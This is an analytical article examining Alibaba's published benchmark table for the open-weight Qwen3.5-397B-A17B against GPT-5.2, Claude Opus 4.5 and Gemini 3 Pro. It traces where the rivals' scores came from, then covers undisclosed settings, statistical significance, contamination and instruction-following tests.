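# Qwen3.5-397B-A17B benchmark results against GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro

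## The release, the models compared and what the press reported

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (Qwen3.5 for short) is a large language model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba released it on 16 February 2026, the eve of the Lunar New Year, as the first model in its Qwen3.5 series, and let anyone download it and run it on their own machines. The release included an 84-row table of test scores comparing it with three closed American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3.5 leads on half of the visual tests for which all four models have scores and on two of three tests of instruction following, but trails on most tests of reasoning.

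### The model

According to the press release from Alibaba (2026), Qwen3.5 accepts text, images and up to two hours of video, produces text, and supports 201 languages and dialects. It can process 262,144 tokens (words or fragments of words) at once without special configuration.

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A developer that publishes those numbers has released an open-weight model, which other people can run, study and alter. Qwen3.5's Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and modification, as The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight model race...* explains. Alibaba did not publish the training data or most of the training method, so an outsider can rerun a test on the exact model that Alibaba released but cannot search the training data for the test's questions. Running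 the model is also expensive. The programmer Willison (2026) notes in *Qwen3.5*, a post on his blog, that the download is 807 gigabytes, and the sample commands in the model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, spread the model over eight graphics processors.

Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is a mixture-of-experts model. The numbers in its name are its total parameters, 397 billion, and the parameters it uses on any one token, 17 billion or about 4 percent. According to the model card by Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the series, the network has 60 layers, each with 512 small subnetworks called experts. For every token, a layer uses eleven experts, ten that a router picks for that token and one that handles all tokens. Press accounts were slightly imprecise about this. The Decoder reported that 17 billion parameters are active per query, and SiliconANGLE reported ten networks per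 prompt in *Alibaba releases multimodal Qwen3.5 mixture of experts model* (2026). The router picks again for each token, so a long answer uses far more than ten experts. The design reduces computation but not storage, since all 397 billion parameters must be available in case the router picks them.

By default, the model runs in thinking mode, writing out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Developers can switch this off, and Alibaba's chat service lets users choose between Auto, Thinking and Fast. Thinking takes more time and tokens and tends to help on hard problems, so test results depend partly on the setting.

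Alibaba also sells access to a hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus. Its press release uses Qwen3.5-Plus as a second name for the downloadable model, but the model card describes it as the hosted version "with more production features", including a context window of one million tokens and built-in tools. Willison quotes the Qwen researcher Junyang Lin to the same effect. The difference matters for reading the scores because Alibaba published them under the open-weight model's name, while customers who pay for Qwen3.5-Plus get the same network with search and a code interpreter added.

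### The three US models

All three American models were between two and three months old when Qwen3.5 appeared. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) announced Google's new generation on 18 November 2025. Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December. GPT-5.2 comes in three versions, Instant, Thinking and Pro. Alibaba's table labels its column only "GPT5.2", but on several tests its scores match OpenAI's for Thinking. On the science test GPQA Diamond, for example, both give 92.4, while OpenAI gives 93.2 for Pro.

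GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro cannot be downloaded, so customers use them through apps and APIs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, for example, lists the model as available in Anthropic's own apps, through its API and on three cloud platforms. The developers have not disclosed the models' sizes. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) ranks Claude models lowest for openness about architecture. *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, an article from the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, calls all three "almost certainly much larger" than Qwen3.5, which is a common guess.

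Qwen3.5 costs $0.40 per million input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens through Alibaba's interface, according to The Decoder. OpenAI charged $1.75 and $14 for GPT-5.2 at launch, and Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 therefore cost about six times as much per output token as Qwen3.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 about ten times as much. The price gap for a finished task can be different because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

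The February table compares an open model with the closed leaders of the preceding winter, and newer models have since been released. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page in that research group's model database, ranked the model second of 148 at its release and now ranks it 61st of 240. Alibaba has also replaced its own model, and Qwen's release log lists Qwen3.6 in April 2026 and Qwen3.8 in August. In mid-November Alibaba unveiled a new flagship, Qwen4-Max, which it said outscored Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests, as Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported. Alibaba kept that model's weights closed, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026).

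### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. In the simplest case, the score is the percentage of questions a model gets right. GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-5.2 scored 92.4 percent on it, and Qwen3.5 scored 88.4 percent according to Alibaba's table.

Some benchmarks test the model as an agent, which takes a series of actions with software tools, and the grader checks the outcome. The grading rule can be wrong. Anthropic describes a case from τ²-bench, a test in which the model plays a customer-service agent. A customer wanted to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbade, so the benchmark's expected answer was a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy allowed a cabin upgrade, and that an upgraded ticket could then be changed. The grader marked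 this as a failure. Alibaba used a corrected version of the airline tasks for its own table.

Other rows are not percentages of correct answers. For the translation test WMT24++, a separate AI model rates the quality of each translation, and Alibaba reports the average over 55 languages. Difficulty also varies widely. The best of the four models scores 12 on the visual test ZEROBench and 100 on the mathematics contest HMMT. An average over the whole table would therefore mean little, and a count of first places is a crude but less misleading summary.

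### Alibaba's table

The table has 40 rows for language and 44 for vision. Each half has six columns, for Qwen3.5, the three US models and two other Chinese models. One of these is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The other is an older Alibaba model, which is Qwen3-Max-Thinking in the language half and Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, a model specialized for images, in the vision half. Alibaba Cloud's release post, *Qwen3.5*, contains the same table. Two medical scores for Qwen3-VL differ between the post and the model card, but the scores for Qwen3.5 and the three US models match.

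The counts below compare Qwen3.5 only with the three US models. "First" means Qwen3.5 is strictly ahead of all three, and "last" means it is strictly behind all three. Both columns count only rows where all four models have a score.

| Group | Rows | Rows with all four scores | Qwen3.5 first | Qwen3.5 last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language** | **40** | **40** | **5** | **11** |
| Knowledge | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
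| Instruction following | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Long context | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| STEM | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| General agent | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Search agent | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Multilingualism | 8 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Coding agent | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Vision** | **44** | **34** | **17** | **1** |
| STEM and puzzles | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| General questions about images | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
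| Text recognition and documents | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Spatial intelligence | 11 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Video | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Visual agent | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical images | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Across the 40 language rows, Qwen3.5 ranks first among the four models on 5, second or third on 24 and last on 11. It is ahead of GPT-5.2 on 15 rows, Claude on 13 and Gemini on 17, so each US model beats it more often than not. One of its five first places depends on leaving out the other Chinese models. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, a set of expert questions, Qwen3.5 scores 48.3, above the three US models but below Qwen3-Max-Thinking (49.8) and Kimi K2.5 (50.2).

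Qwen3.5 does better on vision. It is first on 17 of the 34 rows where all four models have scores, ties with Gemini for first on one more, and is last only once, on a video test. It beats GPT-5.2 on 26 of the 35 vision rows where both have a score, Claude on 34 of 37, and Gemini on 23 of 39. One of the 17 first places, on a test called BabyVision, depends on a score Qwen3.5 got with a code interpreter, which let it run programs while it answered.

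Across the language and vision rows combined, Qwen3.5 is ahead of GPT-5.2 on 41 of the 75 rows they share, Claude Opus 4.5 on 47 of 77, and Gemini 3 Pro on 40 of 79. These majorities depend partly on how many vision rows Alibaba chose to print. With 20 instead of 44, the result could easily have gone the other way. Some rows also overlap. Four language rows derive from one older exam, MMLU, and three use questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so a strength or weakness on that material is counted several times. A half-point lead also counts as much as an eighteen-point lead.

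DeepLearning.AI's article gives a higher figure for vision, 28 wins over all three US models in 44 tests. The published rows yield at most 25. That total counts the 17 clear first places, the tie, and seven rows with missing scores. On three of those seven, Qwen3.5 beats Gemini, the only US model with a score, and on the other four no US model has a score. A US model leads on each of the three remaining rows with blanks.

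### How the press described the release

In its press release, Alibaba described the model as "rivaling leading frontier models in both versatility and performance". Most news reports repeated some version of this and attributed it to the company. Reuters wrote that Alibaba claims to beat major US models on several benchmarks, in a story that the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK carried as *Alibaba looks to beat benchmarks with Qwen push* (2026). The table supports that claim. Reuters also wrote that the published benchmarks only show the new model outperforming its predecessor and the three US models. This is wrong for the full table, where at least one US model is ahead on 35 of the 40 language rows.

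Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.5-Plus, Undercutting Gemini 3 Pro on Cost* (2026) reported a narrower claim, that the model matches Gemini 3 Pro at a fraction of the cost. "Matches" is fair by rows won, 40 against 38 with one tie, if the visual tests get the weight Alibaba gave them. SiliconANGLE limited its claim to "some tasks" and cited HMMT as a case where Qwen3.5 beats Claude but not GPT-5.2. That is true of the table's February 2025 HMMT row, but in the November row Claude also beats Qwen3.5, by 93.3 to 92.7.

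The Decoder gave the most detailed breakdown of the results by ability. According to its caption for the language table, Qwen3.5 has top scores in instruction following and multilingualism but trails the competition in reasoning. The Decoder also reports that the model leads most tests of document comprehension and text recognition, and that its biggest gains are in agent tasks. These claims cover whole groups of tests, and some seem better supported than others. The multilingualism claim looks odd because Qwen3.5 is first in only one of the eight multilingual rows.

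MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Alibaba's Latest Open-Weight Qwen3.5 Enters a Crowded Field* reported that Alibaba's comparisons came from internal evaluations and that nobody had independently verified them. Verdict said much the same and limited the claim of parity to "select measures". Both outlets were writing about the release, when the main evidence available was Alibaba's own table. Alibaba had picked the tests, chosen the settings for its own model and published its rivals' scores alongside.

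## Where the scores come from and how large a lead must be to count

A developer that publishes a table like Alibaba's runs its own model on every test. For rival models, it can either pay for access and run the tests itself or copy published scores. Copying is cheaper. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, put the cost of one suite of tests at $2,304 for GPT-5.2 at its highest setting, and that suite is much smaller than Alibaba's 84-row table. Copying can also be fairer to the rival, since OpenAI knows better than Alibaba how to get good results from GPT-5.2. The drawback is that each copied score was produced under its own settings, so two scores in the same row may come from very different tests with the same name.

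*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's technical report on its own model, puts an asterisk on every score that Moonshot measured itself. It also gives each rival model's reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-5.2 ran at "xhigh", OpenAI's maximum, Claude Opus 4.5 ran with extended thinking, and Gemini 3 Pro ran at high.

Alibaba Cloud does not say which rival scores it copied or at what effort the rivals ran. Its notes cover details such as which version of a test it used and how it kept Qwen3.5's memory from overflowing during web searches. Alibaba did run some of the tests on rival models itself. For MathVision, which sets mathematics problems with diagrams, it reports the better of two runs for each of the other models, one with a formatting instruction in the prompt and one without.

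### Tracing the rivals' scores

Many of the scores are easy to trace. OpenAI published its results in the GPT-5.2 launch post, Anthropic in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a technical document released with the model), and Google on the DeepMind product page *Gemini 3 Pro*. Each cell below gives Alibaba's figure first and the developer's own figure second. "None" means the developer's launch results include no such score.

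| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.4 / 92.4 | 87.0 / 87.0 | 91.9 / 91.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.0 / 80.0 | 80.9 / 80.9 | 76.2 / 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 54.0 / 62.2 | 59.3 / 59.3 | 54.2 / 54.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 38.2 / 37.9 | 66.3 / 66.3 | blank / none |
| IFBench | 75.4 / none | 58.0 / none | 70.4 / none |

Nine of the 14 scores match exactly, which makes copying the obvious explanation.

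Both mismatches concern GPT-5.2. On Terminal-Bench 2, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) gives GPT-5.2 a score of 62.2, while Alibaba gives it 54.0. Moonshot also lists 54.0, without an asterisk, so the lower figure was already public. It probably comes from a different harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and time limits during a test. Anthropic and Google both used a harness called Terminus-2. If the 54.0 also comes from Terminus-2, it is the better number for comparing the three US models, but it understates what GPT-5.2 can do with OpenAI's preferred setup. Qwen3.5, at 52.5, is 1.5 points behind GPT-5.2's lower score and 9.7 behind its higher one.

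On OSWorld-Verified, where a model operates a desktop computer, Alibaba lists GPT-5.2 at 38.2 but appears to have copied the score from the wrong column. That score belongs to GPT-5.2-Codex, a variant for programming, and GPT-5.2 itself has 37.9. The error is tiny compared with the differences among other results for GPT-5.2. Moonshot measured 8.6, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* later listed 47.3. Qwen3.5's 62.2 is higher than all of these scores.

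The IFBench scores must come from somewhere other than the launch results. The most likely source is Artificial Analysis, which runs this instruction-following test and publishes the results on its *IFBench Benchmark* page. Alibaba may also have run the test itself.

Many of the other scores seem to come from Moonshot, a competitor of Alibaba. Moonshot marked 42 scores for the three US models as its own measurements on tests where Alibaba also gives a figure, and 21 of them are identical in the two companies' tables. These include all nine scores on LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, and the video tests MMVU and Video-MME. Two companies running these tests separately would very rarely agree to the decimal that often, so Alibaba almost certainly copied Moonshot's results.

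On the customer-service test τ²-bench, Claude's six-point lead over Gemini may come mostly from a difference in grading, and so may Qwen3.5's 1.3-point lead over Gemini. According to Alibaba's notes, all models got the corrected airline tasks that Anthropic had proposed. This fits Claude's 91.6 in Alibaba's table, which is the average of the scores Anthropic reports for the retail tasks (88.9), the corrected airline tasks (87.8) and telecom (98.2). But Gemini's 85.4 is the number on Google's own page, and Google seems to have used the original airline tasks. The same page lists 84.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, which is the average of Anthropic's three scores for that model with the uncorrected airline tasks. The correction raised Claude Opus 4.5's airline score by almost 18 points, and without it Claude's average would be close to Gemini's.

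Alibaba's scores for GPT-5.2 also show smaller discrepancies. It lists 35.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, where OpenAI reports 34.5, and 43.8 on the tool-use test Tool Decathlon, where OpenAI reports 46.3. On CharXiv, which asks about charts in scientific papers, Alibaba gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 68.5, which is the score Google lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be another column mix-up or a coincidence.

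None of this seems intended to make the rivals look worse. Swapping Alibaba's figure for Moonshot's would change whether Qwen3.5 is ahead of a US model in four comparisons, and in three of them Alibaba published the figure that is worse for Qwen3.5. Alibaba has Claude at 84.8 on the programming test LiveCodeBench and 84.0 on the mathematics test IMOAnswerBench, both above Qwen3.5, while Moonshot's runs put Claude at 82.2 and 78.5, both below. Alibaba also has Gemini ahead of Qwen3.5 on the video test LVBench, while Moonshot's run would put it behind. The exception is SimpleVQA, which asks factual questions about pictures. Alibaba has Claude at 65.7, just below Qwen3.5's 67.1, and Moonshot has it at 69.7.

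### Settings that Alibaba did not disclose

The settings are known for scores that match the developer's own. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at maximum effort on these tests. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 at its default "high" effort, allowed up to 64,000 tokens of thinking on most tests, and averaged five runs. These settings are demanding, so the rivals were not handicapped on the rows where the scores match.

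The scores from tests that Alibaba ran itself are harder to judge, and there are probably many of them. On MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam in several languages, Alibaba's scores for all three US models are slightly below the ones their developers published, by 0.1 points for GPT-5.2, 0.7 for Claude and 1.2 for Gemini. These differences suggest that Alibaba ran the test again. A strange result on PolyMATH, a test of mathematics in many languages, also suggests a new run. GPT-5.2 has the best score of the four models on every mathematics contest in the table, but it scores 62.5 on PolyMATH, 19 points below Gemini. Either a low effort setting or a problem with how the grader reads its answers would explain this.

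A model's effort setting can change its score by a few points. At medium effort, Claude Opus 4.5 matches Claude Sonnet 4.5's best result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. At its highest effort, it scores 4.3 points higher. But more thinking does not always help. Anthropic's 80.9 for Opus 4.5 on that test comes from a run with extended thinking off, and the model scored 80.6 with it on.

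Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic found that up to 13 percent of Terminal-Bench runs failed for technical reasons, mostly because the test machines ran out of memory. After Anthropic fixed this, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 54.2 to 56.7 with the same harness. Alibaba's table uses the 54.2 figure. Epoch AI, which runs SWE-bench Verified itself, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77 percent and Gemini 3 Pro at 73, three to four points below the developers' own scores. Qwen3.5's 0.2-point lead over Gemini on SWE-bench Verified is therefore too small to be meaningful.

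### The blank cells

Ten of the 44 vision rows lack a score for at least one US model, and four of those lack all three. Alibaba says only that these scores are "not yet available or not applicable".

This is plausible for most of the blanks, which are concentrated in tests of specialised skills, such as marking objects in an image or operating an Android phone. Neither OpenAI nor Google included these tests in its launch results, so Alibaba had no published scores to copy, though it could have paid to run the tests on the US models itself.

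ScreenSpot Pro tests whether a model can find the right button or menu in a screenshot of professional software. Alibaba's table lists 72.7 for Gemini, 65.6 for Qwen3.5 and 45.7 for Claude, but no score for GPT-5.2. OpenAI had published a score of 86.3 two months earlier, which would have been the highest in the row. GPT-5.2 used Python to get that score, and OpenAI adds that results without it are much lower, so Alibaba could argue that the score is not comparable. But Alibaba published scores for Qwen3.5 with a code interpreter on two other visual tests, and it could have included OpenAI's score here with a footnote explaining the difference.

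The missing 86.3 makes Qwen3.5 look better, but not every missing score does. Moonshot had measured Gemini 3 Pro at 20.7 on OSWorld-Verified, more than 40 points below Qwen3.5, yet Alibaba left Gemini's cell empty. It also used a much higher score for GPT-5.2 than the 8.6 Moonshot had measured.

### How much of a lead is chance

Even with identical settings, a small lead can be luck. The questions in a test are a sample of those that its makers could have written, and another sample would have produced a slightly different score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is

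√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

IFBench has about 300 prompts, and Qwen3.5 scored 76.5 percent. The standard error is the square root of 0.765 × 0.235 / 300, which is 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. A model's score on an unlimited supply of similar prompts would usually be within two standard errors of its measured score, which for Qwen3.5 means between about 72 and 81. GPT-5.2's 75.4 is well inside that range.

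GPT-5.2's score also has an error of about 2.5 points. If the two errors are independent, the error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.5 points. Qwen3.5's 1.1-point lead is about a third of that. IFBench would need more than 11,000 prompts for a lead this small to be distinguishable from chance, so the exact number of prompts hardly matters.

The table below applies the formula to six tests. The last column gives the gap that chance would produce only about one time in 20 between two models with similar scores, again assuming independent errors.

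| Test | Questions | Qwen3.5's score | Standard error | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 91.3 | 5.1 | 14.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 88.4 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| IFBench | about 300 | 76.5 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76.4 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 28.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,000 | 87.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

GPT-5.2's 6.8-point lead on Humanity's Last Exam is far too large to be due to chance. Its 4.0-point lead on GPQA Diamond is not conclusive by this measure. On AIME 2026, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, even a perfect score would be only 8.7 points above Qwen3.5's.

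These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because both models answer the same questions. If a test contains many hard questions, both scores drop and the difference between them barely changes. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference. If Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.2 disagreed on 45 of the 300 IFBench prompts, with Qwen3.5 right on 24 and GPT-5.2 right on the other 21, the standard error of the difference would be roughly √45 / 300, or 2.2 points instead of 3.5.

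Even with the paired calculation, the IFBench lead is too small to count. A gap of 1.1 points is about three prompts. In the best case for Qwen3.5, it wins those three and the two models agree on all the others. If two equally good models differed on only three prompts, one of them would win all three by chance one time in four. The paired calculation could matter more for other rows, but it requires the results for each question, and Alibaba published only the totals, without error margins.

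For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic reports 59.27 percent plus or minus 1.34 over 1,335 trials, and the formula gives the same margin. But this margin is too narrow, because the test has only 89 tasks and Anthropic ran each one 15 times. Repetition averages out a model's luck on a given task but does not add new tasks. The uncertainty about how Claude would do on other terminal tasks could be as high as 5.2 points, which is what the formula gives for 89 tasks. Alibaba evidently repeated some tests as well, though it does not say how often. Its AIME score of 91.3 percent equals 27.4 of 30 problems, which a single run cannot produce.

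The standard error measures only the uncertainty from which questions a benchmark happens to include. The eight-point gap between the two published Terminal-Bench scores for GPT-5.2 is additional to that.

### Contamination

A model can also do well on a test because the questions or answers were in its training data. This is called contamination, and it is hard to prevent even when a developer tries. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it removed documents that contained five or more of a test's exact question-and-answer pairs, or in which more than 40 percent of the 20-token sequences overlapped with a test. It also searched for "canary strings", unusual markers that some test makers put in their files so that developers can filter them out.

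Rephrased AIME questions got through anyway, along with official solutions. Anthropic noticed because of answers like the following. In one problem, the answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator of a probability in lowest terms. Claude made a mistake near the end and got 27,903/32,768, which would make the sum 60,671. But Claude wrote that the sum was 237, the correct answer to the problem, which it had presumably memorised.

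Alibaba has published nothing comparable for Qwen3.5. Its release post mentions "stricter filtering" of the training data but does not state whether this included a search for test questions. Running the tests again would not show whether the model had memorised the answers, because memorised answers would still be marked correct.

New contests offer some protection against memorised answers. The 2026 AIME took place in February, after all three US models came out and only days before Qwen3.5 did. Qwen3.5 scored 91.3 on it, against 94.8 and 92.7 on two 2025 rounds of the HMMT contest. The drop would probably be larger if its 2025 results depended mainly on memorised answers. This is weak evidence, because the contests differ in difficulty and have few problems. No such check exists for GPQA and the MMLU family of exams, whose questions have been online for years.

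### The models that Alibaba left out

Alibaba's table, published on 16 February 2026, omits two newer US models that were already available. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* dates the model of that name to 5 February, and OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex the same day.

Alibaba could have copied OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.3-Codex, although eleven days was little time to test the model on dozens of benchmarks and OpenAI had not yet opened it to outside developers through its API. Alibaba had probably seen those scores, because the 38.2 it printed for GPT-5.2 on OSWorld-Verified appears in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex, in the same row as the new model's 64.7. Qwen3.5 beats GPT-5.2 by 24 points on this test but loses to GPT-5.3-Codex by 2.5. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3, almost 25 points above Qwen3.5.

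There is a similar hint about Claude. On 10 February, Anthropic corrected an MMMU-Pro score in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 from 70.7 to 70.6. MMMU-Pro is a test of college-level questions about images. Alibaba's table lists 70.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 on this test, while Moonshot's lists 74.0. The match between Alibaba's figure and Anthropic's corrected score could be a coincidence.

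Including Claude Opus 4.6 would have hurt Qwen3.5 on some benchmarks and helped it on others. Artificial Analysis measured Opus 4.6 eight points above Opus 4.5 on Humanity's Last Exam and three points above it on GPQA. A three-point gain would turn Qwen3.5's narrow lead over Claude on GPQA into a narrow deficit. On IFBench, Opus 4.6 scored five points lower than Opus 4.5, so Qwen3.5's lead over Claude would have grown. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, gives Opus 4.6 a score of 156, compared with 152 for Opus 4.5 and 157 for GPT-5.2. By that measure, Alibaba did compare its model with the strongest general-purpose rival at the time.

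Alibaba compared Qwen3.5 with the standard version of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Pro had been on sale since December and scores higher on several of the same tests. On the web-search test BrowseComp, Pro scores 77.9 and GPT-5.2 scores 65.8. Qwen3.5's 69.0 beats the three US models in Alibaba's table, but Pro would have beaten it unless Alibaba counted the 78.6 that Qwen3.5 scored with a different way of managing its memory. Pro costs $168 per million output tokens, 12 times as much as GPT-5.2, which makes leaving it out easier to defend.

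## Instruction following: first on two tests of three

Instruction following is the only language category in which Qwen3.5 leads on most tests. These tests measure whether a model obeys the details of a request, such as a word limit, a required format or a rule the user set earlier in the conversation.

| Test | Grader | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
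| IFEval | program | 94.8 | 90.9 | 93.5 | 92.6 |
| IFBench | program | 75.4 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| MultiChallenge | AI model | 57.9 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 67.6 |

The Decoder reported that Qwen3.5 has the best scores on IFBench and MultiChallenge, which matches Alibaba's table, even counting the two other Chinese models. The caption about "top scores in instruction following" is too broad, because on IFEval Qwen3.5 is third of these four models and fifth of all six in the table.

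### IFEval

Google researchers designed IFEval so that it could be graded without human judgment. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) lists 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences, a forbidden word or an answer without commas. The test has 541 prompts, each containing one or more of these instructions. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and wants the answer in fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so an answer under the limit would pass even if it named the wrong person.

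Even these checks can be scored in different ways. If a user wants an email to end with a certain sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, a strict check fails the response because of the extra asterisks. To allow for such cases, Zhou and colleagues added a loose score, which also accepts a response if it passes after the program strips formatting marks, the first line or the last line. Either score can be the share of whole prompts or of single instructions followed. GPT-4 scored from 76.9 to 85.4 percent, depending on the version of the score. Alibaba Cloud does not say which version it used, and that 8.5-point range is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the four models here.

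Most of the gaps are also small enough to be due to chance. If the scores count whole prompts, Qwen3.5's result has a standard error of 1.1 points, and it trails GPT-5.2 by 2.2 points, less than the 2.9 needed for statistical significance. Only GPT-5.2's lead over Claude is large enough. IFEval has become too easy to tell strong models apart, and even some models with two billion parameters now score above 80.

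### IFBench

One reason for the high scores is that developers train for IFEval. The makers of Nemotron-4 340B, for example, generated training data from IFEval's own list of instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test the suspicion that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of instruction without getting much better at following new ones. IFBench has 58 new constraints that a program can also check. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires every *n*th word to be in French. The researchers attached the constraints to 300 requests from real chatbot users and had people check that each combination made sense. When they published the test in July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent.

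Qwen3.5's 1.1-point lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to be statistically significant. Its 6.1-point lead over Gemini falls just short of significance if the models' errors are independent, but models tend to fail on the same prompts, as Pyatkin and colleagues found when they ran five older models on similar prompts. The lead over Gemini would be significant if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 85 of the 300 prompts, and it is probably real. The 18.5-point lead over Claude is almost five times its standard error, too large to be explained by chance.

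The result depends on thinking mode. A page titled *Qwen* in the online directory Design for Online lists an IFBench score of only 51.6 for Qwen3.5, crediting its data to Artificial Analysis and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It also lists an overall index of 40.1, while Artificial Analysis gave the model 45 at release. The lower figures are probably for the model with thinking switched off. If so, switching it off lowers Qwen3.5's IFBench score by about 25 points, to below Claude's 58.0.

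Smaller Qwen3.5 models show the same pattern. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads 54 of IFBench's constraints over conversations of four to ten user turns. Thinking raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5 27B solved from 22.3 to 37.6 percent, and the 9B model's share from 16.0 to 28.0 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest that thinking lets a model plan around the constraints and check them before it answers.

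### Why Claude scores low

Claude's 58.0 may therefore be partly due to settings, since Alibaba does not say whether Claude ran with thinking on. But settings are unlikely to explain all of it. Xu and colleagues ran three other Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) with thinking on, and none satisfied more than half of the individual IFBench constraints, while both Gemini models in the study did. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, a small model that ran with thinking off, matched both Sonnets. Claude Opus 4.5 is also last of the four on IFEval and MultiChallenge, and nine points behind Qwen3.5 on MAXIFE, a multilingual instruction test.

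Claude may give more weight to the task than to the constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A model may have to break that rule to write a usable recipe, but IFBench scores only whether it followed the rule. The researchers report that many models prioritize the task in such cases, while models trained specifically on checkable constraints prioritize the constraint. They did not test Claude Opus 4.5, which came out months later, so this explanation is a guess.

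Xu and colleagues found some evidence for this in the second half of their benchmark, where AI judges grade responses to open-ended instructions, such as keeping a certain tone or writing for a certain audience. Claude Opus 4.6 came first there, and Sonnet 4.6 came third, up from sixth on the checkable constraints. However, the design of this half favours Claude. Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks, the researchers kept only those it had solved, and it was one of the three judges.

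In the same study, the 14 models ranked similarly on the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean identical order), which is a reason not to dismiss checkable constraints altogether. A model that is good at counting words and placing keywords is usually good at keeping a tone too. But the models ranged from very small ones to leading ones, which makes a high correlation easy to get, and the order at the top did change.

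A low IFBench score matters most to someone who needs exact output, such as a developer whose software breaks if the answer has an extra line. It is much weaker evidence of how a model handles ordinary requests. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that their constraints can seem contrived, and that a program can't check the answers to many real users' requests.

### Training on checkable constraints

A constraint that a program can grade is also easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the program scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models this way on 29 new constraints and the 25 from IFEval, none of which appear in IFBench. The scores of an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench.

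They also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and much older Alibaba model. Training runs took about a day on average, on eight graphics processors. The trained model scored 53.7 on IFBench, within five points of Claude Opus 4.5's score in Alibaba's table, but solved only 15 percent of the problems on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers attribute its poor results elsewhere to starting from a raw model, without the usual training for conversation. Still, a model can evidently do fairly well on IFBench while doing very badly at other tasks.

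*VerIF*, a 2025 study of similar training, also found that the skill carries over to new constraints. A model trained on five broad types of constraint, including length, keywords and style, improved on most types of instruction in IFEval, including some that the training had left out.

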